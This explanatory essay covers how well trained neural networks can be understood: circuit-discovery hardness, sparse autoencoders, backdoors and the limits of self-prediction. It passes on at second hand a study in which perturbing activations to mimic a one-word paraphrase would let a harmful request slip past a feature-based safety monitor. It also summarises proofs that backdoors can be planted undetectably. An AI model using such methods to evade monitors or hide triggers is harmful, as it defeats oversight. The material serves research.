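# Understanding trained neural networks: what their makers and the networks themselves can know

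## What a trained network is and what it would mean to understand one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. What it computes depends on a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Programmers decide how the units connect, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, making repeated small corrections until the network does well on a large collection of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, and so do programs that recognise faces or predict the shapes of proteins. Because nobody wrote the weights, researchers disagree about how well anyone understands a trained network, and about whether an AI system could come to understand its own weights better than its makers do.

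### From random numbers to a working network

A network's units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each output of the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function turns any negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A given number and arrangement of neurons allows an enormous family of possible functions, one for each setting of the weights. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe training as a search through that family for a member that predicts well.

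The search needs a measure of error, called the loss. Take a network so small that it has a single weight, w, and outputs w times its input. For the input 2, the right answer is 10. If w starts at 3, the network outputs 6, and the squared loss is (10 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w, which here is −16, so raising w a little would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by an amount that depends on a small number called the learning rate:

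new w = old w − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.05, w goes from 3 to 3.8, the output rises to 7.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. After more rounds, w approaches 5.

Training a real network applies the same step to all its weights at once, starting from random values. Experiments are needed to determine how much the result depends on those values. Stein and Raidl point out that, unlike in the one-weight case, the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others, and each correction changes the slopes for the other weights at the next step. So a weight's final value usually can't be explained without referring to other weights.

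After this process, developers often train the network further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. This is roughly how a program that continues any text becomes a chatbot. The new examples show a chatbot answering questions politely, and gradient descent adjusts the network to produce similar answers.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published its 405 billion weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, describe how it works step by step in *A Full Description of an LLM*, on the site If Anyone Builds It. Llama splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each token. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the lookup table alone contains about 2.1 billion weights.

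Each token's list of numbers then passes through 126 layers. Each layer first runs an attention step, which compares the token with the ones before it and draws in information from those that match. This step can make the numbers for "right" reflect whether the passage is about directions or correct answers. The layer then runs a step made of ordinary neurons. Both steps add their output to the list instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and every layer reads from it. After the last layer, the program converts the list into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

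### A short program and a long result

The code for all this is short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a small GPT in 200 lines of plain Python and describes everything beyond them as efficiency. A small usable product takes more code, but a patient programmer could still read all of it. Willison's *nanochat* puts another Karpathy project, which trains a small ChatGPT-style model and serves it through a web page, at around 8,000 lines.

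Large language models can have trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Reading out one trillion weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 32,000 years. Most of the information in those weights came from the training data, which for Llama ran to 15.6 trillion tokens, so short training code is weak evidence that the trained network has a short explanation. Whether such an explanation must exist is a mathematical question.

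Length is only part of the difficulty. A trillion thermometer readings would take just as long to recite, but anyone could say what each one meant. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also contained many numbers. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number meant and predicted what changing it would do. They say nobody on Earth can do this for the 16,384 numbers that Llama stores for the word "right".

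People often call what is in the weights "emergent", which here means structure that training produced and nobody designed. The word's other uses cause confusion. Some researchers speak of emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that larger models show and smaller ones lack, which is a separate claim. Physicists use the word for properties that, as Ganguli (2026) puts it, arise from interactions and are not present in the individual particles. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) adds a condition from complexity science: a few higher-level variables should be able to replace the low-level detail, as temperature does for the molecules in a gas. In this last sense, calling a network emergent implies that a simpler description of it exists, though other people use the same word to argue that no such description will be found.

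### Five things that "understanding a network" can mean

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think it is a mistake, and possibly a sales technique, to call these systems mysterious. People designed and built them, know what they are for, and know what function they are trained to approximate. They don't think the networks' surprising behavior counts against this, since pendulums and databases also behave in ways nobody can predict or control.

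The blogger kripken (2026) grants a good deal of that and still disagrees. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery. kripken argues that we know a network's task and machinery but not its algorithm. A large enough network can in principle run any algorithm, while a single neuron cannot even pick out the legal moves in chess, so knowing how one neuron works is not enough to know the algorithm. kripken suspects that the two sides mostly mean different things by "understanding". That seems right, and since the word covers at least five different achievements, it is useful to separate them.

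One is *knowing how the network was trained*, which means having the code, the data and the settings. This is most of what Guest and colleagues have in mind. A model's developers have it, but outsiders often don't. Meta published Llama's weights but neither its training data nor the program that trained it. Even full knowledge of the training process gives only a limited ability to predict its results. Stein and Raidl note that researchers who can inspect every part of a training run still choose the scheme for the random starting weights largely by guesswork, because they can rarely foresee even in outline what a given scheme will lead to.

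Understanding a network can also mean *predicting what it will do* on inputs nobody has tried, without simply running it, since anyone with a copy can do that. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) includes prediction in its definition of understanding, which is having a mental model that captures a domain's structure and helps one predict and compress its data. Such understanding comes in degrees, and by that standard an experienced user with good hunches about a chatbot understands it a little, but not much. Gyges observes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that even reading the training code won't tell you what poem the finished model will write, so you have to ask it for one.

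*Explaining the algorithm the network runs* goes further. As kripken points out, if you know that a chess program looks only three moves ahead, you can beat it with a trap that takes four. If you know that it only recalls memorised positions, you can play unusual moves until it has nothing to recall. You wouldn't learn either fact from the description "it plays chess" or from looking at the arithmetic. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) distinguishes good explanations of this sort from merely true ones by whether they help predict what the system will do in circumstances beyond those already observed. But you can predict a system without being able to explain it, just as you can predict a friend's reaction without knowing what happens in the friend's brain.

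Engineers usually have a more practical goal, which is *to change the network at will, with known effects*. Changing a network is easy, since every weight is a number in a file, but it is hard to predict what else will change. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a language model stored a concept in one place, yet could alter the model's knowledge of it by editing somewhere else. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the explanation behind it is right.

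The most demanding of the five is *proving what the network will never do*. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the formal version, called verification. Someone specifies the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs, and a program tries to determine whether any allowed input leads to an unsafe output. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs might be all slightly brighter or darker versions of one photograph of a stop sign, and the unsafe outputs every label except "stop sign". A proof that no allowed input leads to an unsafe output covers even pictures nobody has tested, but it does not show how the classifier recognises stop signs. For a chatbot, the specification itself is an obstacle, because nobody knows how to write the set of harmful replies as a formula.

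### What it would mean for a system to understand itself

The phrase "the system understands itself" is just as vague. It could mean that a language model *reports its current activations*, for example that it is representing the text in front of it as French. Later layers read the residual stream that earlier layers added to, so the model could use this information in its answer, but the answer may not reflect any of it accurately.

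It could also mean that the model *describes its lasting dispositions*, such as a tendency to give in when a user insists. These depend on the weights and persist across conversations. A model can describe them correctly just because its training text described similar models, or because its fine-tuning examples contained the very sentence it produces.

*Analysing a file of its own weights*, as an outside researcher would, is a different task. A network uses its weights at every step but never receives them as input, so the model would need access to the file and software to examine it. The file would be far too long to paste in as text. Even at three tokens per number, Llama's weights would come to about 1.2 trillion tokens, roughly a thirteenth of the number it was trained on. A different model with the same file and tools could attempt the analysis equally well.

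A fluent answer to a question doesn't show that a network has any of these abilities. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it replied that, among other things, it would like to remember earlier conversations better. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on If Anyone Builds It, they give this reply almost no weight, because language models will also tell you that they are hungry or that they met someone on vacation. Their doubt is reasonable for casual conversation, but it doesn't settle what a controlled test would find.

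### Emergent orders, opacity and self-editing

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *On AI "Black Boxes"* that we cannot fully explain trained networks. He calls them "emergent orders", an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Like markets, they result from human action but not from human design. Such orders come out of a long search for whatever works, and the search does not favour what people can understand. Ball also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that even someone with perfect information can learn what some systems will do only by carrying out every step. If networks are like this, there may be no account of why they work that is simple enough for people to grasp, and forcing them to be understandable would make them weaker. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that the complexity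 that makes today's models powerful also makes them opaque.

Ball says it "may well be" that networks will never be perfectly explainable, but he expects engineers to make them fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable. These views fit together a bit awkwardly, because a strictly irreducible system would resist prediction as much as explanation. Ball must mean that only the outlines of a network's behavior are predictable. It matters how much of the behavior that covers, and his general argument cannot settle the question. His comparison with markets is also weak in one respect. He calls emergent orders self-adaptive, and a reader's comment under his essay questions how well the idea fits. A market keeps adjusting for as long as it exists, whereas a trained network's weights stay fixed while researchers study them, which ought to make the work easier.

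Philosophers called this kind of predicament epistemic opacity before large language models existed. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run too fast and through too many steps for anyone to check. He later extended the idea to deep networks, whose internal representations, according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), may match no concept that people have a word for. Both definitions are relative to a knower, so a process that is essentially opaque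 to a human might not be to a machine that can store and check more steps. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity does not come from the knower's limits, in which case a more capable knower would not remove it.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the AIs of summer 2025 understood the mess of weights inside them no better than we understand the neurons in our skulls. They also claim, with dread, that this will change if AIs keep getting smarter. AIs may learn to understand and edit their own weights, or they may build a new and more comprehensible kind of AI that can understand itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date or measurement for either claim. The comparison with neurons works well enough for what a model can tell about itself from the inside. It works less well for a model analyzing its weights as a file, because anyone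 with access can give a model its weights, but nobody can give a person a complete readout of their own brain.

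## What has been proved about the difficulty of explaining a network

Counting shows that most possible networks have no short explanation. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one file in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever language the description is in. Training doesn't pick weights at random, though, so a trained network could easily be one of the exceptions.

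### Behavior with no short description

The neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that networks trained on hard tasks are probably not exceptions. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to write such rules down in books. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that Go's rules are "heavy tailed", meaning that after you learn any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays well must contain that information in some form.

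Lillicrap and Kording expect broader abilities to be even harder to compress. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many unrelated facts about each. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Nobody can derive such facts from a principle, so a system has to store them. They add that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that nobody can understand the compressed versions either.

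This is a conjecture, and they say researchers might start looking for a proof. It also fails to distinguish the information a network stores from how the network uses it. A phone directory is hard to shorten, but one sentence explains how to look up a name. A network could likewise store millions of arbitrary facts and retrieve them all in the same simple way. This distinction helps less with Go, where skill seems to depend more on judging positions than on recalling facts.

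### Searching for the responsible neurons

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's neurons together with the connections between them. Suppose you want the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network when you switch off everything else. A network of only 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 1.1 quadrillion. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 36 years, and a 51st neuron would double that.

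A cleverer method might work without trying every possibility. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method, and NP is the class for which someone can efficiently check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no NP-hard problem has an efficient method.

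*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding the smallest circuits in a multi-layer perceptron is NP-hard, whether the question is about a single input or every possible input. Multi-layer perceptrons are plain stacks of neurons, and they form part of every transformer.

One of their proofs uses a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether a party includes k guests who all know each other. They build a network whose number of neurons is the number of guests plus the number of pairs who know each other, plus two. They choose the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when k such guests exist. For k = 10, that is 57 neurons. Anyone who could quickly find small circuits in every network could therefore quickly solve this problem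 for every party.

Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or one as close to the minimum in percentage terms as one likes. These theorems don't rule out an efficient method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the minimum size.

Looking only for very small circuits doesn't help enough either. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 1,000. Adolfi and colleagues show that if a second conjecture, written FPT ≠ W[1], is true, no method has a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, even if that time is allowed to grow very fast with the size of the circuit.

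In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), the same researchers classify many more questions. Some of them turn out to be easy:

| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the same output on one input? | NP-complete (NP-hard, but in NP) |
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the same output on every input? | Complete for a class that theorists believe is harder than NP |
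| Would switching off some set of at most u neurons change the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Which neurons respond strongly to every input in one group and to none in another? | Efficient |
| Which circuit gives the same output on one input and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Efficient |

The last question can be solved simply, by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last one switched off is a neuron that circuit needs. A network of a thousand neurons requires at most a thousand tests. However, the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method that also removes one component at a time. It finds circuits that look right on the test inputs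 but fail on others. Provable guarantees are possible in some settings, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a method that provides them for finding circuits in vision models.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that any efficient method will fail on some networks, but the networks in these proofs are built to encode party puzzles, and nobody would train such networks. Engineers solve large NP-hard problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate the one-input questions into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist. They also accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but say that the evidence so far "speaks against this", because current methods disagree with each other and often find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is fairly weak, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

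Adolfi and colleagues have one theorem about methods that are allowed to fail sometimes. It rules out efficient methods that fail in only a small number of cases, but an efficient method that failed on one network in a thousand could still be possible, because a thousandth of all possible networks is an enormous number. The theorems also concern stricter explanations than most people want. Someone can understand a car without knowing the smallest set of parts with which it would still drive. An explanation that predicted the output correctly on nearly all inputs would satisfy most engineers, but Adolfi and colleagues leave approximation of the output to future work.

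### Several explanations for one network

Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It might compute whether at least one is on and then exclude the case where both are. Or it might check for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. The two procedures agree on all four inputs, so no one can tell from the network's behavior which one it runs.

Researchers therefore test explanations by intervening inside the network. They pick a step in the proposed procedure, such as "at least one switch is on", and a translation rule that specifies how the activations encode the answer to that step. Then they run the network on two inputs, copy the encoded answer from one run into the other, and check whether the output matches the procedure's prediction. The score is the share of swaps for which it does. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction.

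*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that the test becomes meaningless if the translation rule can be arbitrarily complicated. With flexible rules, scores exceeded 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no procedure, so the high scores must have come from the translation rule. Allowing only simple, linear rules makes the test meaningful again, but assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. The paper also cites earlier work showing that many different algorithms can match the same network.

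Some philosophers do not find this alarming. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behavior and intervene. Biologists already study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. This approach works well for descriptions at different levels, which can all be true together, but it helps less with the two switch procedures, which are rivals at the same level. An experiment can decide between them if they predict different effects from damaging some neurons, but if their predictions never differ, it is hard to see what an engineer loses by picking the wrong one.

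### Proving how far a stand-in can be wrong

Many neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers rarely explain these models neuron by neuron. Instead, they train a second network to imitate part of the model with components that are easier to label. A common type, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations at one layer from a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is supposed to stand for something recognizable, such as mold growth. Researchers can learn about the model from these labels only if the imitation is good.

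*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports attacks on these stand-ins in five families of small language models and introduces a way to prove limits on their errors. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that explanation is impossible.

To attack the autoencoders, the researchers rephrased sentences, recorded the activations, and searched the range those activations spanned for the point that most disrupted the 20 most active features. When one word was replaced by a synonym, GPT-2's sparse autoencoder kept about 11 of the 20 on average across layers, while the one for Google's Gemma 2 2B kept 17 or 18. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, GPT-2's figure fell to about 5. The main example was a question about how someone could culture a laboratory sample, and one permitted change was replacing "someone" with "somebody". The search removed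 all four biology features from the top eight, so a safety monitor checking for those features would have missed the request.

However, the search could pick any point in the range, including points that no real sentence produces. So the example shows that feature labels can be unstable near a real input, but not that typing "somebody" would fool a monitor. GPT-2 itself also changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so some of the changes in the features may have been accurate.

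To prove a bound for every point in a range at once, a program passes a box of activations through both the stand-in and the part of the model it imitates. When the program can't describe the possible results exactly, it uses a simpler shape that is certain to contain them, so the estimated error may be too large but never too small. The paper's one formal proposition is that if the program certifies a bound δ, the two outputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, everywhere in the box. The running time grows as d²m, where d is the length of the residual stream and m is the number of features. Ladner and Althoff used a computer and the proof language Lean 4 to check the steps they added to an existing verifier.

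They then knew that the worst error lay between the largest one their attacks had found and the bound they had certified. Both numbers rose in GPT-2's later layers, so loose estimates alone don't explain the growing error. But when they retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with verification in mind, the certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features dropped from 74 to 14. This suggests that much of the problem comes from how people train these stand-ins for the network. Some of it remains, since they could still guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive a paraphrase. They also can't yet combine the guarantees for single layers into one for a whole model.

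### Behavior that someone has hidden

Someone can also deliberately make a network hard to explain, for example by adding a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient tester will find it by trying inputs and watching outputs.

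A second theorem covers inspectors with full access, including to the weights, architecture and training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn over random features, in which training adjusts only how the network combines a fixed set of randomly chosen functions of the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every efficient test flags honestly trained and backdoored networks with almost equal probability. The dishonest trainer can use the prescribed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers.

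These backdoors are hard to find in typical cases, not only in the worst case, because cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. The theorem is narrow, though. Its full-access version doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way, and it requires somebody who is trying to hide something. Ordinary training could also produce behavior that nobody manages to find, but this theorem gives no particular reason to expect that. Still, if its assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can be reliable for every network.

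### Explanations that are not proofs

Proof may be too high a standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, hopes to find rigorous explanations that fall short of proof. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network is similar because it predicts its training data far better than a random network would.

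ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible machines made of logic gates. Such a machine turns 3n bits into 3n bits and never sends two inputs to the same output. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the machine behaved randomly, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so you would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. If a machine has no such cases, its structure presumably explains why.

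The conjecture says there is an efficient checking program that accepts every machine with this surprising feature when given some reasonably short piece of advice, but rejects 99% of random machines whatever advice it is given. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The 99% version allows the checker to accept a plausible argument for a wrong conclusion, as long as this doesn't happen too often.

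ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, though someone might still find a checker that works. ARC says a refutation could make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, also from ARC, proposes a way to score such explanations. The score is the sum of how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behavior still is once you accept the explanation, and lower is better. This approach is a promising way around the hardness results, but so far it is a research program based on a conjecture.

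### A hardness assumption that turned out false

Many results in complexity theory relied on the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that any method for solving 3-SAT must take exponential time, where 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 28, 2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, covered OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false.

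The new method's running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog (2026). For a million variables, √log n is about 4, so, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from a million to around a quarter of a million. That is still far too slow to be practical, and P ≠ NP remains an open conjecture. The NP-hardness theorems about circuits therefore still imply that no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP.

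The results about small circuits are in a slightly weaker position because they depend on the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1]. The refuted hypothesis implied this conjecture, according to the encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis*. There is now one less reason to believe the conjecture, but it has not been refuted. Flum and Grohe survey other links between the two subjects in *Parameterized Complexity and Subexponential Time*. The theorem about methods that sometimes fail uses further conjectures, which Adolfi and colleagues don't name in their proof sketch.

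The backdoor theorems depend on problems that nobody can solve in polynomial time, and the new 3-SAT method is much slower than polynomial time. But people believed the exponential time hypothesis largely because decades of effort had produced no faster method. Much of the case for P ≠ NP and for the security of cryptography also rests on failed attempts to find faster methods, so it is reasonable to be a little less sure of both than before.

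### Whether an AI reader faces the same limits

Adolfi and colleagues set up their problems so that the results cover any method, whether humans or machines carry it out. An AI would be faster, but speed helps little with exponential growth. A machine a million times faster would finish the 50-neuron search in about 19 minutes instead of 36 years, but a 70-neuron search would take it about 37 years. An AI might well discover better shortcuts for the networks that people actually train, and the theorems don't rule this out. The backdoor theorems also apply to any efficient inspector, and even a more intelligent inspector can't choose between two explanations if no possible experiment distinguishes them.

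The limit from compressibility differs in that it depends on the reader, as Humphreys's epistemic opacity does. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a superhuman AI might understand networks that no human ever could. ARC plans for something similar in *Competing with sampling*, where an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, and an algorithm would use it to estimate how the network behaves. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, hopes for a single explanation of a trillion-parameter network, itself about a trillion parameters in size, that would help answer random questions about the network. A machine could use such an explanation to predict the network's behavior even though the network's makers still couldn't explain it to each other.

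All these results apply equally to a model that reads a copy of its own weights, whether or not self-reference adds a further limit.

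## Whether a system can contain a full account of itself

People often argue that no mind can fully understand itself. To do so, a mind would need a complete model of itself. Because that model would be part of the mind, it would have to include a model of itself, and so on without end, and no finite mind has room for an endless series. A perfectly detailed map of England laid out in an English field has the same problem. It has to show the map in the field, and that smaller map has to show an even smaller one.

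The argument holds only if a complete description must, like the map, contain a separate picture of every part, including the picture itself. A note on the map reading "a copy of this map lies here" would convey the same information without any regress. Programmers use a similar trick.

### Programs that print themselves

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give this example in the language Python:

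```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name s. In it, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` turns into a single percent sign when Python fills the gap. The second line fills the gap in s with s itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The filled gap completes the first line of the program, and the rest of the template supplies the second.

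The program avoids the regress by using the same text twice, both as a template and as what fills the template's gap. The program can make a description of the text by copying it, so the text doesn't need to contain one.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this works for any computation, not just printing. His recursion theorem guarantees that, for any procedure that accepts a program's text and perhaps some other input, there is a program that applies the procedure to its own text. Replacing "print" in the quine with the procedure produces such a program, which first assembles its full source code and then runs the procedure on it. A program can therefore count its own characters, search itself for errors or simulate itself on a different input, just as it could with any other program.

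A related argument does hold, but it concerns a machine's state at one moment, not its code. Thomas Breuer published it in 1995 as *The Impossibility of Accurate Self-Measurements*. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem, an observer inside a system can't tell all of the system's states apart, because at least two of them leave the observer in the same state. Outside quantum physics, this follows from counting. Suppose a machine has ten switches and uses four to record the positions of all ten. The four switches allow 16 records, but the ten have 1,024 possible settings, so each record has to cover 64 settings on average.

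This limits what a neural network's activations can record about themselves. It doesn't limit knowledge of the weights in the same way, because the weights stay fixed and a disk outside the network can hold all of them.

### Networks trained to output their own weights

A network can't output all its weights at once. An output neuron that reads from 100 other neurons needs 100 weights, so there are always more weights than outputs. Chang and Lipson mention two image generators that used 1 million and 12 million weights to produce pictures of 784 pixels.

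Chang and Lipson avoided this problem by having their network output one weight at a time. The network receives the weight's position as a list with one entry per weight, all zeros except for a single 1. Giving the position as a plain number would work badly because a network's output changes smoothly with its input, while weights 500 and 501 may be very different. But connecting the list to the first layer takes more weights than the list has entries, so the network would again need more weights than it has. Chang and Lipson therefore set those connections at random and did not require the network to reproduce them, so it reproduces only part of itself.

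The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and 20,100 weights to reproduce. Training was awkward because every correction to the weights also changed the right answers. After 100 passes, the sum of the squared errors had fallen from 90.16 to 32.10, so the typical error per weight fell from 0.067 to 0.040. Chang and Lipson got much lower error by alternating this training with regeneration, a step that replaced every weight with the network's own prediction of it. Ten rounds brought the sum down to 0.86 and the typical error to 0.0065.

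Regeneration without any training quickly drove all the weights to zero. A network of zeros outputs only zeros, so it is a perfect copy of itself but useless. Regeneration also shrank the weights when combined with training, which probably accounts for some of the improvement, since smaller weights produce smaller errors. Chang and Lipson report that the final weights were still about the same size as those in a normal network.

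Another version of the self-reproducing network also had to recognize handwritten digits. It got 90.41% of them right, while an identical network with no other task got 96.33%, so having to reproduce itself made the network wrong more than two and a half times as often. With longer training, the network stayed good at recognizing digits but got worse and worse at reproducing its weights.

Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, doubts that this counts as self-replication, since software outside the network has to do the training and build the copy. Schmidgall wrote a program that trains a small network to output the program's own source code, one character at a time. Once the text is correct, the program saves it as a new file and runs it. Schmidgall then let the programs mutate settings such as the learning rate and compete for 16 places. Over 500 programs, the average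 time to make a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. This design answers the objection, but it copies the training code rather than the trained network, since each new program starts again from random weights.

Neither kind of network understands itself in any interesting sense. Any computer can copy a file of weights perfectly, and doing so requires no understanding of what the weights do. A network that correctly output all 20,100 of its weights would be no closer to explaining what any one of them was for.

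### Predictions that a system can contradict

Someone who understood a system well could predict much of what it does, but self-reference limits prediction. Suppose a program is meant to predict whether any other program will answer yes or no. Using Kleene's theorem, you can write a contrary program that assembles its own source code, runs the predictor on it and gives the opposite answer. The predictor then either gives the wrong answer or fails by never finishing, so no predictor can be right about every program. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Alan Turing used one to prove that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

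If you tell a chatbot to answer yes or no, whichever differs from the prediction written in its prompt, and it follows the instruction, the prediction will be wrong. Its makers can still predict its answer perfectly by turning off the random choice of tokens, running a second copy on exactly the same text, and keeping the result out of the first copy's prompt. The problem arises only when a prediction reaches the system and changes what it does. Often the prediction changes nothing. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of France will still say Paris after reading a prediction that it will.

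Karl Popper argued in 1950, from Kurt Gödel's theorems, that no system can predict itself. Takács traces the argument to Popper and notes that Michael Scriven (1965) and Donald MacKay (1967) took it up in discussions of free will. Takács concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That conclusion is right only if determinism includes the claim that someone inside the world could predict everything in it. The contrary program, which does the opposite of whatever is predicted of it, is still deterministic. Popper argued again that no system can predict itself in a later book, *The Open Universe*, and a review in the London Review of Books calls this a "reasonable" objection to the idea of a fully predictable world.

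It is also hard for a machine to predict its own behavior in advance. If it simulates its whole run step by step, it has to simulate the simulation too. A run of a million steps takes at least a million steps to simulate, so the prediction can't be ready before the run ends. This is the same regress as with the map, but in time instead of space. However, a machine doesn't always have to simulate every step. A program whose last line prints "done" could find that line in its code and predict its final output long before reaching it.

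Such shortcuts can't always work. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, by the physicist David Wolpert, proves that no computer can reliably predict every physical system outside itself before the event. The proof is a version of the liar paradox with two computers. In a simple form, you ask the first computer whether the second will answer yes, and the second whether the first will answer no. If the first correctly says yes, then the second also says yes, which is wrong because the first didn't say no. If the first correctly says no, then the second also says no, which is wrong because the first did say no. So at least one of them must make a mistake.

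This holds however fast the computers are, and even if their input includes the correct answer. It doesn't depend on chaos or quantum physics, and it also applies to "computers" that include human beings. Wolpert later put prediction, observation and memory into one mathematical framework in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates it with control included. The 2007 paper concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. The sense is limited because one contrived question is enough to make a predictor fallible, and a computer that failed only on such questions would still be an extraordinarily good predictor.

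### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

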